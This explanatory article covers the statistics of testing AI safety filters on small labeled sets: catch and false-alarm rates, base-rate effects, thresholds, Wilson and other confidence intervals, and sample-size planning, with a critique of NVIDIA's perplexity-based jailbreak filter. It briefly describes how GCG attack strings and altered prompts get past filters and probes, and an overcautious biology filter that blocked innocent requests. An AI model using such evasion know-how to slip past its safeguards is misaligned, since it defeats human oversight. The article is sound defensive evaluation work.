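# How Much a Small Labeled Test Set Can Show About an AI Safety Filter

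## What a test of a safety filter measures

An AI safety filter is a classifier that flags harmful text entering or leaving an AI system. Some filters, usually called guardrail models, are language models trained specifically for this job. Others are general-purpose language models prompted with a written policy, or probes, which are small classifiers that run on the internal activations of the model they protect. Companies add filters because a chatbot's own training to refuse dangerous requests sometimes fails, and because some users write jailbreaks, prompts designed to make it fail. Before relying on a filter, a company or an outside evaluator needs to know how often it is right. They usually test it on examples that people have already labeled harmful or harmless, and they often have only tens or hundreds of these.

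### Where the filter sits, and why labeled examples are scarce

The simplest arrangement puts the filter in front of the model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous medical questions, tests filters that block queries they judge unsafe, so that the user gets a standard refusal, and pass the rest to the model. A filter can also check the model's answer before the user sees it, or judge the question and answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call the last kind an exchange classifier. They built one at Anthropic because some harmful answers look harmless without the question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter that sends flagged biology requests to a less capable model instead of blocking them.

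The same filter can give different results depending on which text it checks. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defenses, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran an open filter called WildGuard on harmless prompts that look harmful. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them when it saw only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it also saw the model's answer. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the best-balanced of 18 guardrail models missed 13.65% of the unsafe reasoning and 10.60% of the unsafe final answers. A filter that will check answers therefore needs a test on answers, because a test on prompts supports claims only about prompts.

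Such tests are small mainly because good examples are hard to get. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that gathering enough examples to train a classifier is "time-consuming and costly", and that developers often lack samples for each risk on their platform. Test examples have to come from the same limited supply. Some harms are also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a team that drew 10,000 messages at random could expect about one of the first kind and five of the second. Qualified people then have to judge the examples. OpenAI had psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors rate the model's responses in such conversations, and even they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The conversations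 are also private, and few organizations will want to share examples about weapons. A team with sixty good harmful examples may therefore be unable to get more for some time.

### Four counts and what follows from them

Suppose a team tests a safety filter on 60 harmful prompts and 120 harmless ones. Each prompt has a reference label, which is the judgment of harmful or harmless that the team scores the filter against. The filter flags 57 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3 of the harmless ones.

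| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 117 | 120 |
| Total | 60 | 120 | 180 |

The usual measures all come from these four inner cells. The catch rate is the share of harmful examples that the filter flags, 57 out of 60, or 95%; the miss rate is the remaining 5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags, 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. Precision, which is computed along the top row instead of down a column, is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, here also 57 out of 60, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all examples that the filter gets right, (57 + 117) out of 180, or 96.7%. The F1 score, which many filter papers report as their main result, is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. In counts, it is twice the number of caught examples, divided by that figure plus the number of misses and false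 alarms, or 114 / (114 + 3 + 3) = 95%.

Three different measures all come out at 95% only because the invented numbers give the filter three errors of each kind, and this coincidence hides how different their denominators are. The catch rate is calculated from 60 prompts, the false-alarm rate from 120, and only accuracy from all 180. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes the same point about text classifiers generally, that the sample size that matters is the number of cases used to calculate the particular measure, not the total number of labeled texts. If the team added a thousand harmless prompts, it would learn a good deal more about false alarms but nothing more about misses. One more miss would lower the catch rate by 1.7 percentage points, whereas one more false alarm would raise the false-alarm rate by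 only 0.8.

The denominator for precision is the number of flagged prompts, which depends on the filter, whereas the team chose the other two denominators, 60 and 120, before the test began. If the filter had wrongly flagged ten harmless prompts instead of three, the denominator for precision would have been 67.

### Why some measures move with the mix

Harmless text is easy to find, so the team could have collected 1,200 harmless prompts instead of 120. If it had, and the filter had made errors at the same rates, the filter would have raised 30 false alarms.

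| | 60 harmful, 120 harmless | 60 harmful, 1,200 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 95% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Precision | 95% | 65.5% |
| F1 | 95% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 97.4% |

The filter's precision has dropped by almost thirty points, even though the filter is no worse. Precision compares a count from the harmful column with a count from the harmless column, so it changes whenever the relative size of the columns changes. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a worked scenario in which both error rates stay fixed and precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the prevalence of the positive class (here, the harmful share) falls from a half to one in a thousand. F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it has the same problem, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues in the related setting of language models that grade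 other models' outputs.

Accuracy went up because it is a weighted average. Baygin and colleagues write it as the catch rate times the harmful share, plus the share of harmless examples correctly passed times the harmless share. The invented filter is right on 97.5% of harmless prompts and 95% of harmful ones, so a larger share of harmless prompts raises the average. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the general rule that accuracy rises with the share of positive cases (here, harmful prompts) when the catch rate is higher than the share of negative cases correctly passed, and falls when it is lower. When 1% of the examples are harmful, a rule that never flags anything scores 99% accuracy while catching none of them.

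*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on an open filter, reports F1 scores of 95.9 for prompts and 71.9 for responses on the benchmark that goes with WildGuard. It attributes the gap to harmful responses being hard to detect, which may well be right. But the paper also says that most of the response examples in that benchmark are safe, and such a mix would lower F1 even if the filter were equally good at both tasks. Separate false-alarm and miss rates would settle the question. *HaloGuard 2.0* does give these for its smaller prompt filter, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%, pooled over benchmarks.

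### The threshold

Most filters give each example a score and flag it when the score passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful examples but also flags more harmless ones, so a filter's catch rate is always its rate at a particular threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, and their filter's catch rate applies at that setting.

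Anthropic presents the same trade-off as a boundary across a range of biology requests, from clearly benign to clearly harmful. When its model Claude Fable 5 launched, the boundary was so far toward the benign end that the filter stopped many requests that were almost certainly innocent. An update in August 2026 moved the boundary and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. But Anthropic had also rewritten the filter's rules and retrained it, and retraining can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, whereas changing the threshold alone can only trade one kind for the other.

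Researchers describe a filter across all thresholds with the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at each one. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* (Li, 2024) explains that the area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC does not depend on the mix of harmful and harmless examples, but it covers all thresholds, while a deployed filter uses only one. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe that separated ordinary harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUC of 0.93. At its working threshold, the probe blocked none of the prompts that an attack had altered, because the attack had lowered their scores into the range of benign prompts.

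### Counting the filter's blocks and not the model's refusals

Papers on jailbreak defenses often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer, instead of any of these measures. This rate depends on both the filter and the model, because an attack fails if the filter blocks it or if the filter lets it through and the model refuses.

Wang and colleagues measured both the attack success rate and the pass rate, which is the share of attacks that got past the filter. The two can differ greatly. A filter that looks for text a language model finds improbable let through 95.8% of attacks on the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over nine kinds of attack. The attack success rate was 23.9% with this filter and 23.7% with no filter, so the filter did not lower it, though the 23.9% alone might suggest that the filter stopped three attacks in four. Llama Guard, when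 placed after the model, has a pass rate of 22.5%, identical to its attack success rate, apparently because the denominator includes every attack, even those the model had already refused. The catch rate for a filter in that position should be calculated only over harmful answers.

An evaluator can separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals with little work. When a filter blocks a prompt, the system prints a fixed refusal text in place of the model's answer, so the evaluator can count the blocks by exact match and then count the model's refusals among the remaining prompts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, did this with two open models. When the filter received the text that an attacker would actually send, it blocked 28 to 30 prompts out of 100, and the model refused another 34 to 44. The filter accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals that would have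 been credited to it in a results table. The model might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway, so the evaluator needs a second run with the filter off to measure what installing it changed.

### The same problem in medicine

A test for harmful text has the same structure as a test for a disease, and medical researchers have spent decades studying how to judge a disease test from a limited number of patients. Their terms apply to safety filters almost unchanged. The medical terms below follow *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests.

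| Medicine | Machine learning | Safety filters | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test (the test under evaluation) | Classifier | Safety filter | The filter at its set threshold |
| Target condition | Positive class | Harmfulness under a stated policy | Present in 60 prompts |
| Reference standard | Ground truth, gold label | Reference label | The team's judgment of each prompt |
| Sensitivity | Recall, true positive rate | Catch rate | 57 of 60 |
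| One minus specificity | False positive rate | False-alarm rate | 3 of 120 |
| Positive predictive value | Precision | Precision | 57 of 60 |
| Prevalence | Class balance | Base rate, the harmful share of real traffic | Unknown; one third is only the team's choice |

Safety filters and medical tests share more than terminology. Both give a quick, fallible result in place of a slow expert judgment, their two kinds of error do different damage, and the condition they test for is usually rare where the test is used. OpenAI makes the same comparison, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

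Sensitivity and specificity looked stable in the table of mixes because they do not change when a tester adds more examples of the same kinds. But in medicine, Bossuyt and colleagues write that these rates "are not fixed test properties", because they vary with how patients present and which tests those patients have already had. Similarly, a filter that catches 95% of blunt requests may catch far fewer subtle ones. The problem is worse for filters than for medical tests, because people who write jailbreaks adapt their requests to get past the filter, whereas a tumor does not adapt to a scanner.

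The result of such a test depends partly on chance. Another sixty prompts from the same source might easily have produced one miss or five, and a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, shows how large that uncertainty is. The result also depends on which prompts were used. Sixty prompts copied from a public benchmark may be easier than what users will send, and six thousand more from the same benchmark would be no harder. The practical effect of the error rates depends on how common harmful messages are. In use, they may be only one in several thousand, so nearly all messages would be harmless and the filter would wrongly flag 2.5% of those.

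## Putting a confidence interval on the catch rate and the false-alarm rate

The team's filter caught 57 of 60 harmful prompts, so the best single estimate of its catch rate is 95%. The true catch rate, meaning the share the filter would flag among all harmful prompts of the kind the team sampled, could well be lower. A filter with a true rate of 90% would miss three or fewer of 60 prompts about one time in seven.

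### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method, not the particular interval. Suppose a hundred teams each drew 60 fresh prompts from the same source, ran the same filter and applied the same formula. They would get different intervals, and if the formula worked as intended, about 95 of them would contain the true catch rate. The method's coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true rate. Some popular formulas have coverage far below 95%, so the choice of formula matters.

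The team computes one 95% interval for the catch rate and another for the false-alarm rate. The harmful and harmless prompts are separate samples, so the chance that both intervals contain their true rates is only about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%.

The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test prompts, which exists even if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. The formulas assume that each prompt is an independent draw from the population the claim is about, that the labels are right, and that the team fixed the threshold before it saw the results. The interval will be in the wrong place if the test prompts are easier than real attacks, and too narrow if forty of them reword a single request. The calculation won't reveal either problem, so a confidence interval is best read as the least uncertainty the team could have.

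### The textbook formula and its trouble near 100%

Most introductory courses teach the Wald interval, also called the normal approximation. With n for the number of prompts and p̂ for the observed rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much the observed rate varies from one sample to the next. The multiplier is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For a catch rate of 57 out of 60, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 60), or 0.028, and the interval runs from 89.5% to 100.5%. For a false-alarm rate of 3 out of 120, it runs from −0.3% to 5.3%.

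Evaluators usually cut off such impossible limits at 100% and 0%, but this treats only the symptom. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain few errors also produces a small standard error. If the filter had caught all 60 prompts, the standard error would have been zero and the interval would have run from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, where some models' intervals extended past the possible range and others had no width at all. (The CLT of their title is the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the normal approximation when samples are large.)

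A less visible but more damaging fault is that the Wald interval contains the true rate less often than it should. Suppose the filter's true catch rate is exactly 95%. In a test of 60 prompts, it will catch 59 or all 60 about 19% of the time. With 59 catches the Wald interval starts at 95.1%, and with 60 it is the single point 100%, so both intervals miss the true rate. Actual coverage is about 81%, compared with the nominal 95%. Nearly all of the misses make the filter look better than it is, because they come from lucky samples.

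### The Wilson interval, step by step

Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. He asked of each possible true rate p whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, and he calculated the standard error from p itself instead of from the observed rate. The interval consists of every p that passes. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits. With x for the number of catches and z for 1.96, they are

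( x + z²/2 ± z √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

For the catch rate, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Half of z² is 1.92, so the adjusted number of catches is 57 + 1.92 = 58.92.
2. The adjusted number of prompts is 60 + 3.84 = 63.84.
3. The centre of the interval is 58.92 / 63.84, or 92.3%.
4. Under the root stands 60 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.96 = 3.81. Its root is 1.95, which gives 3.83 when multiplied by 1.96 and 6.0 percentage points when divided by 63.84.
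5. The interval therefore runs from 86.3% to 98.3%.

The same steps for 3 false alarms among 120 harmless prompts give a centre of 4.0%, a half-width of 3.1 points, and an interval from 0.9% to 7.1%.

The interval is not centred on the observed rate. Anglin explains this as the effect of adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes and half failures. These pull the centre toward 50%, strongly in a small sample and hardly at all in a large one. The interval also extends further below 95% than above it, because results vary more at the lower end of this range. The standard error would be 4.4 points if the true rate were 86.3%, but only 1.7 points if it were 98.3%. A filter that scores 95% could therefore plausibly be a good deal worse than its score, but not much better.

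### Three alternatives

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull simplified Wilson's idea in 1998. Their interval adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. With p̃ = (x + 2) / (n + 4), it is

p̃ ± 1.96 × √( p̃(1 − p̃) / (n + 4) )

This interval is easy to calculate by hand. Its upper limit can still exceed 100%, as it would after 60 catches out of 60, but its width is never zero.

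The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a normal curve. Its lower limit is the catch rate at which a filter would catch 57 or more out of 60 only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which it would catch 57 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage never falls below 95%. But catches come in whole numbers, so the coverage can't be precisely 95%, and keeping it from falling below that level usually makes the intervals wider than they need to be.

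Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts with a prior, which is how likely each catch rate seemed before the test. Their default prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Combining the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution. For a single rate, this is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + catches and 1 + misses, here 58 and 4, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. A team that accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true catch rate lies in the interval. People often read ordinary confidence intervals this way too, but that reading is wrong.

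| Method | Catch rate, 57 of 60 | False-alarm rate, 3 of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 89.5% to 100.5% | −0.3% to 5.3% |
| Wilson | 86.3% to 98.3% | 0.9% to 7.1% |
| Agresti-Coull | 85.6% to 98.8% | 0.6% to 7.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 86.1% to 99.0% | 0.5% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 86.3% to 98.2% | 0.9% to 7.1% |

Four of the five methods give a lower limit for the catch rate within a percentage point of 86%, so the choice among those four matters little for this test. Only Wald gives a lower limit above 89%. With more data, the Wald interval also comes close to the others. In Anglin's example of 264 cases found out of 300, the Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

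### When the filter makes no errors

A filter that catches all 60 prompts has an observed miss rate of zero, and there is a quick way to find out how high the true miss rate could still be. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 catches out of 60, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/60, or 5% (the exact limit is 4.9%). After no false alarms on 120 harmless prompts, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 2.5%. The approximation is good for samples above about 30. For smaller samples it is cautious because it overstates the limit. At n = 10, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

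Even a perfect score on 60 harmful prompts is consistent with a filter that misses one in twenty. The upper limit of 3/n on the error rate, where n is the number of prompts, applies only when the filter makes no errors. The same kind of calculation gives a limit of roughly 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two.

The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% risk of being wrong on one side. The intervals in the table are two-sided and allow 2.5% on each side. For zero misses in 60, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals both reach up to 6.0%. Either convention is defensible, and a one-sided limit suits a team that only wants to know how bad the filter might be. But using the rule of three for categories with no errors and two-sided intervals for the rest makes the perfect scores look slightly better than they are, so a team should use one convention throughout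 and state which it is.

### How often each method is right

Researchers check coverage by simulation. They choose a true rate, generate many artificial tests from it, compute an interval for each, and count how many intervals contain the true rate. Three recent papers do this for evaluations of language models or text classifiers.

Anglin varied the sample size from 10 to 250 and the true rate from 50% to 95%. At a true rate of 95%, the Wald interval contained the true rate 66% of the time with 20 cases and 40% of the time with 10. Almost all of the misses came from perfect scores. A classifier that is right 95% of the time gets all 10 cases right about 60% of the time, and each time the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate.

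Anglin found the plain percentile bootstrap just as bad, with 66% and 38% in the same two settings. The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. An evaluator draws 60 results at random from the 60 observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes the catch rate. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates. Many evaluators use the bootstrap because it needs no formula. However, a sample without misses can only produce resamples without misses, so after a perfect score the interval shrinks to a single point, as the Wald interval does. A more elaborate version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, did better but was still unreliable below 75 cases when the true rate was 95%. The team has only 60 harmful prompts, which is below that threshold.

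The other formulas did much better. The Wilson interval's worst coverage was 89%, at 11 cases and a true rate of 95%, but its coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the target. Agresti-Coull's coverage never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper-Pearson's was almost always at least 95%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a longer list of methods on samples of up to 100 examples, as the basis for a Python package called evalstats. For right-or-wrong scores, he used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 artificial tests in each setting. Averaged over all settings, the Wilson interval contained the true rate 95.3% of the time, compared with 82.6% for Wald and 82.5% for the bootstrap. In its worst setting, Wilson's coverage was 90.8%, while Wald and the bootstrap each fell to 16.6%. The bootstrap's average coverage rose from 69% at 15 examples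 to 88% at 50, but only to 91% at 100.

Simulated tests could be harsher than real ones, so Arawjo also drew small samples from real models' results on large public benchmarks and treated each model's score on the full benchmark as its true score. The gap was narrower here, with Wald intervals containing the true score 90.6% of the time and Wilson intervals 95.8%. But a good safety filter has error rates close to zero, where Wald did worst in the simulations.

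Bowyer and colleagues used samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples and drew the true rate at random from between 0% and 100%. With 100 examples, their 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average that gives equal weight to extreme rates and to middling ones, where Wald intervals work reasonably well. When the true rate is 95%, the binomial distribution implies that a Wald interval from 100 examples contains it about 88% of the time.

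| | Anglin | Arawjo | Bowyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes | 10 to 250 | Up to 100 | 3, 10, 30, 100 |
| True rates | 50% to 95% | 2% to 98% | Drawn evenly from 0% to 100% |
| Wald | 66% at n = 20 and rate 95% | 82.6% on average, 16.6% at worst | 92.5% at n = 100 |
| Plain bootstrap | 66% at n = 20 and rate 95% | 82.5% on average, 16.6% at worst | Well below target in small samples |
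| Wilson | 89% at worst | 95.3% on average, 90.8% at worst | Close to target |
| Agresti-Coull | 92.5% at worst | Not tested | Not tested |
| Clopper-Pearson | Almost always 95% or more | 97.6% on average, 95.0% at worst | Wider than necessary |
| Recommended | Agresti-Coull | Wilson | Wilson or Bayesian |

All three papers reject Wald and the plain bootstrap for small samples and accept Wilson. They differ in their first choice, mostly as a matter of taste. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple and conservative, but calls Wilson and Clopper-Pearson perfectly reasonable. Arawjo got marginally better scores from the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method with a different prior, but chose Wilson to keep his package consistent. An evaluator who would rather understate a filter's performance than overstate it could reasonably choose Clopper-Pearson, whose intervals were about 10% wider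 than Wilson's on average in Arawjo's simulations.

The evidence for the uniform-prior Bayesian interval is a little weaker than it looks in Bowyer and colleagues. Their main simulation draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Arawjo held the true rates fixed and found that a Bayesian interval for a single rate had average coverage of 94.9%, but only 81.0% in its worst setting. Very low error rates in very small samples are a plausible cause of the drop. With a uniform prior, one error in ten tests gives an interval that begins at 2.3%, which excludes a true error rate of 2%. For the 60 and 120 prompts of the running test, the Bayesian and Wilson intervals are practically the same.

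The papers also differ on how small a test can be. Anglin found the three better formulas accurate with as few as 10 cases, whereas evalstats does not report statistics on fewer than 15. Arawjo describes that floor as a cutoff he needed to focus the analysis. He says the simulations only loosely informed it, and that a separate problem, correcting the scores given by language-model judges, partly motivated it. Wilson's formula still works with 14 cases, but the intervals from such small tests are too wide to be of much use. For example, nine catches out of ten give a Wilson interval from 60% to 98%.

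In practice, a team can use the Wilson interval for both rates. The Python library SciPy computes it in one line of code.

### An interval for F1

None of these formulas works for the F1 score. They apply to a proportion, meaning a count of successes out of a fixed number of trials, and F1 isn't such a proportion because its denominator varies with the number of false alarms. Papers that report F1 with an interval therefore tend to use the bootstrap, which fails in small samples for the reasons above.

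Anglin proposes a repair similar to Agresti-Coull. Before resampling, the evaluator adds one imaginary catch, one miss, one false alarm and one correctly passed harmless prompt to the results. The running test's counts of 57, 3, 3 and 117 become 58, 4, 4 and 118. The evaluator then draws 184 examples at random from these 184, allowing repeats, and computes F1. After doing this 2,000 times, the evaluator takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the F1 scores as the ends of the interval. For the running test, the interval is roughly 89% to 98%, around the observed 95%. Because every cell of the results table now holds at least one example, a filter with a perfect record no longer gets an interval of zero width.

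Anglin tested the method on simulated classifiers with precision and recall between 50% and 95%, using samples of 30 to 500 texts, 10% of them positive, with 1,000 samples in each setting. The smallest samples were a severe test because they contained only about three positive texts. The plain bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage for samples of 30 to 100 texts, and its coverage was often below 95% for samples of 100 to 300. With the added examples, coverage was almost always at the intended 95%.

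For simple proportions, Anglin compared adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure with adding two of each. Adding two of each overcorrected, so when the resulting intervals missed the true rate, they often lay entirely below it.

Anglin's result is compatible with Arawjo's strong advice against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. Arawjo tested five other kinds of bootstrap, not the one with added examples, and his package deals with averages, not F1. So far, though, only Anglin's own simulations support the version with added examples. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods for measures such as F1. One way to apply them is to put a prior on the shares of the four cells, draw many sets of shares from the posterior, and compute F1 for each.

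However the team computes it, a confidence interval for F1 holds only for the test set's own mix of harmful and harmless examples, because F1 depends on that mix. Separate Wilson intervals for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate avoid both this restriction and the F1 interval computation.

### A published example: 49 attacks out of 50

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for adding filters to applications built on language models. Its documentation page, *Jailbreak Protection*, describes a filter against attacks produced by GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when attached to it. These strings usually look like gibberish. Text has high perplexity when a language model assigns it a low probability. The filter measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt and flags the prompt if either value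 exceeds a threshold. NVIDIA reports that the filter detects 49 of 50 such attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%.

One miss in 50 is an observed miss rate of 2%, with a Wilson interval from about 0.4% to 10.5%, so the filter might let through anywhere from one attack in 250 to one in ten. The claim also covers only one kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues tested a filter of this type on a wider range of attacks, it let nearly all of them through.

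NVIDIA set the default threshold, 1845.65, at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks. A threshold in that position catches 49 of the 50 whatever the filter measures, so the 49 out of 50 is not a test result.

The 50 attacks still provide some information about new attacks from the same source. If all the scores are independent draws from one distribution, the share of future attacks that score below the second-lowest of the 50 follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 49. Its mean is 2/51, or 3.9%, and its middle 95% runs from 0.5% to 10.6%. That range is almost the same as the Wilson interval, but the expected miss rate is about twice the 2% implied by the headline figure. Scoring 50 fresh attacks at the threshold already chosen would give an unbiased estimate of the miss rate.

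NVIDIA doesn't give the number of harmless prompts used to measure the false-alarm rate. It says only that they came from three public collections, AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat, plus 1,000 examples from a fourth, Dolly-15k. The reported rate of 0.04% implies at least about 2,200 prompts, because in a smaller set even one false alarm would round to a higher percentage. One false alarm in 2,500 prompts would be exactly 0.04%.

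Two NVIDIA researchers, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), appear to have used two of the same collections in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. They count 15,140 non-jailbreak prompts in one and about 9,900 in the other. As an upper estimate, if the documentation used all of these and the 1,000 from Dolly-15k, the set held about 26,000 prompts and the filter wrongly flagged about ten.

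| Possible counts behind 0.04% | Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 false alarm in 2,500 | 0.007% to 0.23% |
| 10 false alarms in 26,000 | 0.02% to 0.07% |

The upper limit is three times as high in one case as in the other, and the published percentage fits both. When NVIDIA staff read the false alarms of a related filter on the same data, they found a number of mislabeled examples. With so few false alarms here, a handful of such errors would change the 0.04% substantially. Short prompts may also have lowered the figure, since the filter examines only text of more than 20 words and any shorter prompts in the harmless set would have passed automatically.

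## Deciding how many examples to label

A team can often predict, before labeling anything, that its confidence interval will be wide. It can use the formulas for the interval to calculate how many examples it needs to support the claim it hopes to make.

### Starting from the claim

In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) propose that medical researchers begin by setting "minimally acceptable criteria", the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would justify using a test. Their example is a rule for deciding which children with sore throats should get antibiotics. About 35 in 100 of these children have a streptococcal infection, so a rule that recognises 85% of infections leads to about 30 prescriptions for infected children. The researchers who evaluated the rule would accept at most 40 prescriptions in total. The rule could therefore prescribe antibiotics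 by mistake to at most 10 of the 65 other children, a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

A safety team can reason the same way. If a filter will see 10,000 messages a day, nearly all harmless, and reviewers have time for ten wrongly flagged ones a day, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.1%. The team's claim about the filter needs to include both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because a team can reach any catch rate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

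The number of examples also depends on how the team will use the rate. To find out roughly how good a filter is, the team needs an interval of a certain width. To show that the filter meets a requirement, the team needs the whole interval to lie on the right side of the required rate, which usually takes more examples.

### Estimating a rate to a given width

The usual planning formula turns the Wald interval around. With p for the rate the team expects and w for the half-width it will accept,

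n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

For an expected catch rate of 90% and a half-width of 5 percentage points, the Wald formula gives 139 harmful prompts. The formula is unreliable for catch rates near 100% because the Wald interval is unreliable there. Anglin used the Agresti-Coull interval instead and got 145. The gap widens at an expected rate of 95%, where the Wald formula gives 73 and Anglin got 93.

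| Expected catch rate | ±10 points | ±7.5 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 108 | 245 | 983 |
| 85% | 51 | 89 | 199 | 786 |
| 90% | 40 | 69 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 48 | 93 | 314 |

These are numbers of harmful prompts, not all labeled prompts. Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many harmful prompts, as Malhotra and Indrayan (2010) point out in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*. In each of the last two rows, the team's 60 harmful prompts fall between the entries for 5 and 10 points, and its interval extends about 6 points either side of its centre.

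Using the table requires a guess at the filter's catch rate, which the test is meant to measure, so a team should guess pessimistically. If it expects a rate of 95% and labels 93 harmful prompts, but the filter turns out to catch only 85%, the interval will extend more than 7 points each way instead of 5.

A half-width of 5 points is too wide for false-alarm rates, because most acceptable rates are far below 5%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 harmless prompts.

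### Showing that a rate is better than required

To claim a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the team needs 59 catches without a miss. This follows from the reasoning behind the rule of three, because 0.95ⁿ first drops below 5% at n = 59. To claim a false-alarm rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the team needs 2,995 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same number for ruling out a 0.1% rate of harmful answers from a model, and 299 for a 1% rate.

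These are the smallest tests that a filter could pass, and a good filter will often fail them. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half of what the claim allows, its probability of classifying 2,995 harmless prompts without an error is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or 22%, so it fails the test 78% of the time.

The power of the test is the chance that a good enough filter passes. A team can raise the power by testing more prompts and allowing a few errors. The next table shows examples for the claim of a 95% catch rate. In every row, a filter that catches only 95% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

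| Harmful prompts | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 93% |
| 234 | 6 | 81% | 99% |

For the false-alarm claim, a filter with a true rate of 0.05% needs a much larger test than one with a true rate of 0.01%. The first passes 81% of the time on about 19,500 harmless prompts with up to 12 false alarms allowed. The second passes 92% of the time on only 4,750 prompts with one false alarm allowed. The number of prompts needed depends mostly on the gap between the true rate and the required rate, so certifying a clearly better filter may cost less than labeling a larger test.

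Korevaar and colleagues plan for this distance explicitly. In the sore-throat example they require a sensitivity of 85%, expect 92%, and want a 90% chance of success, which takes 179 children with the infection. A standard approximation reproduces their figure. With p₀ for the required rate and p₁ for the expected one,

n = ( 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

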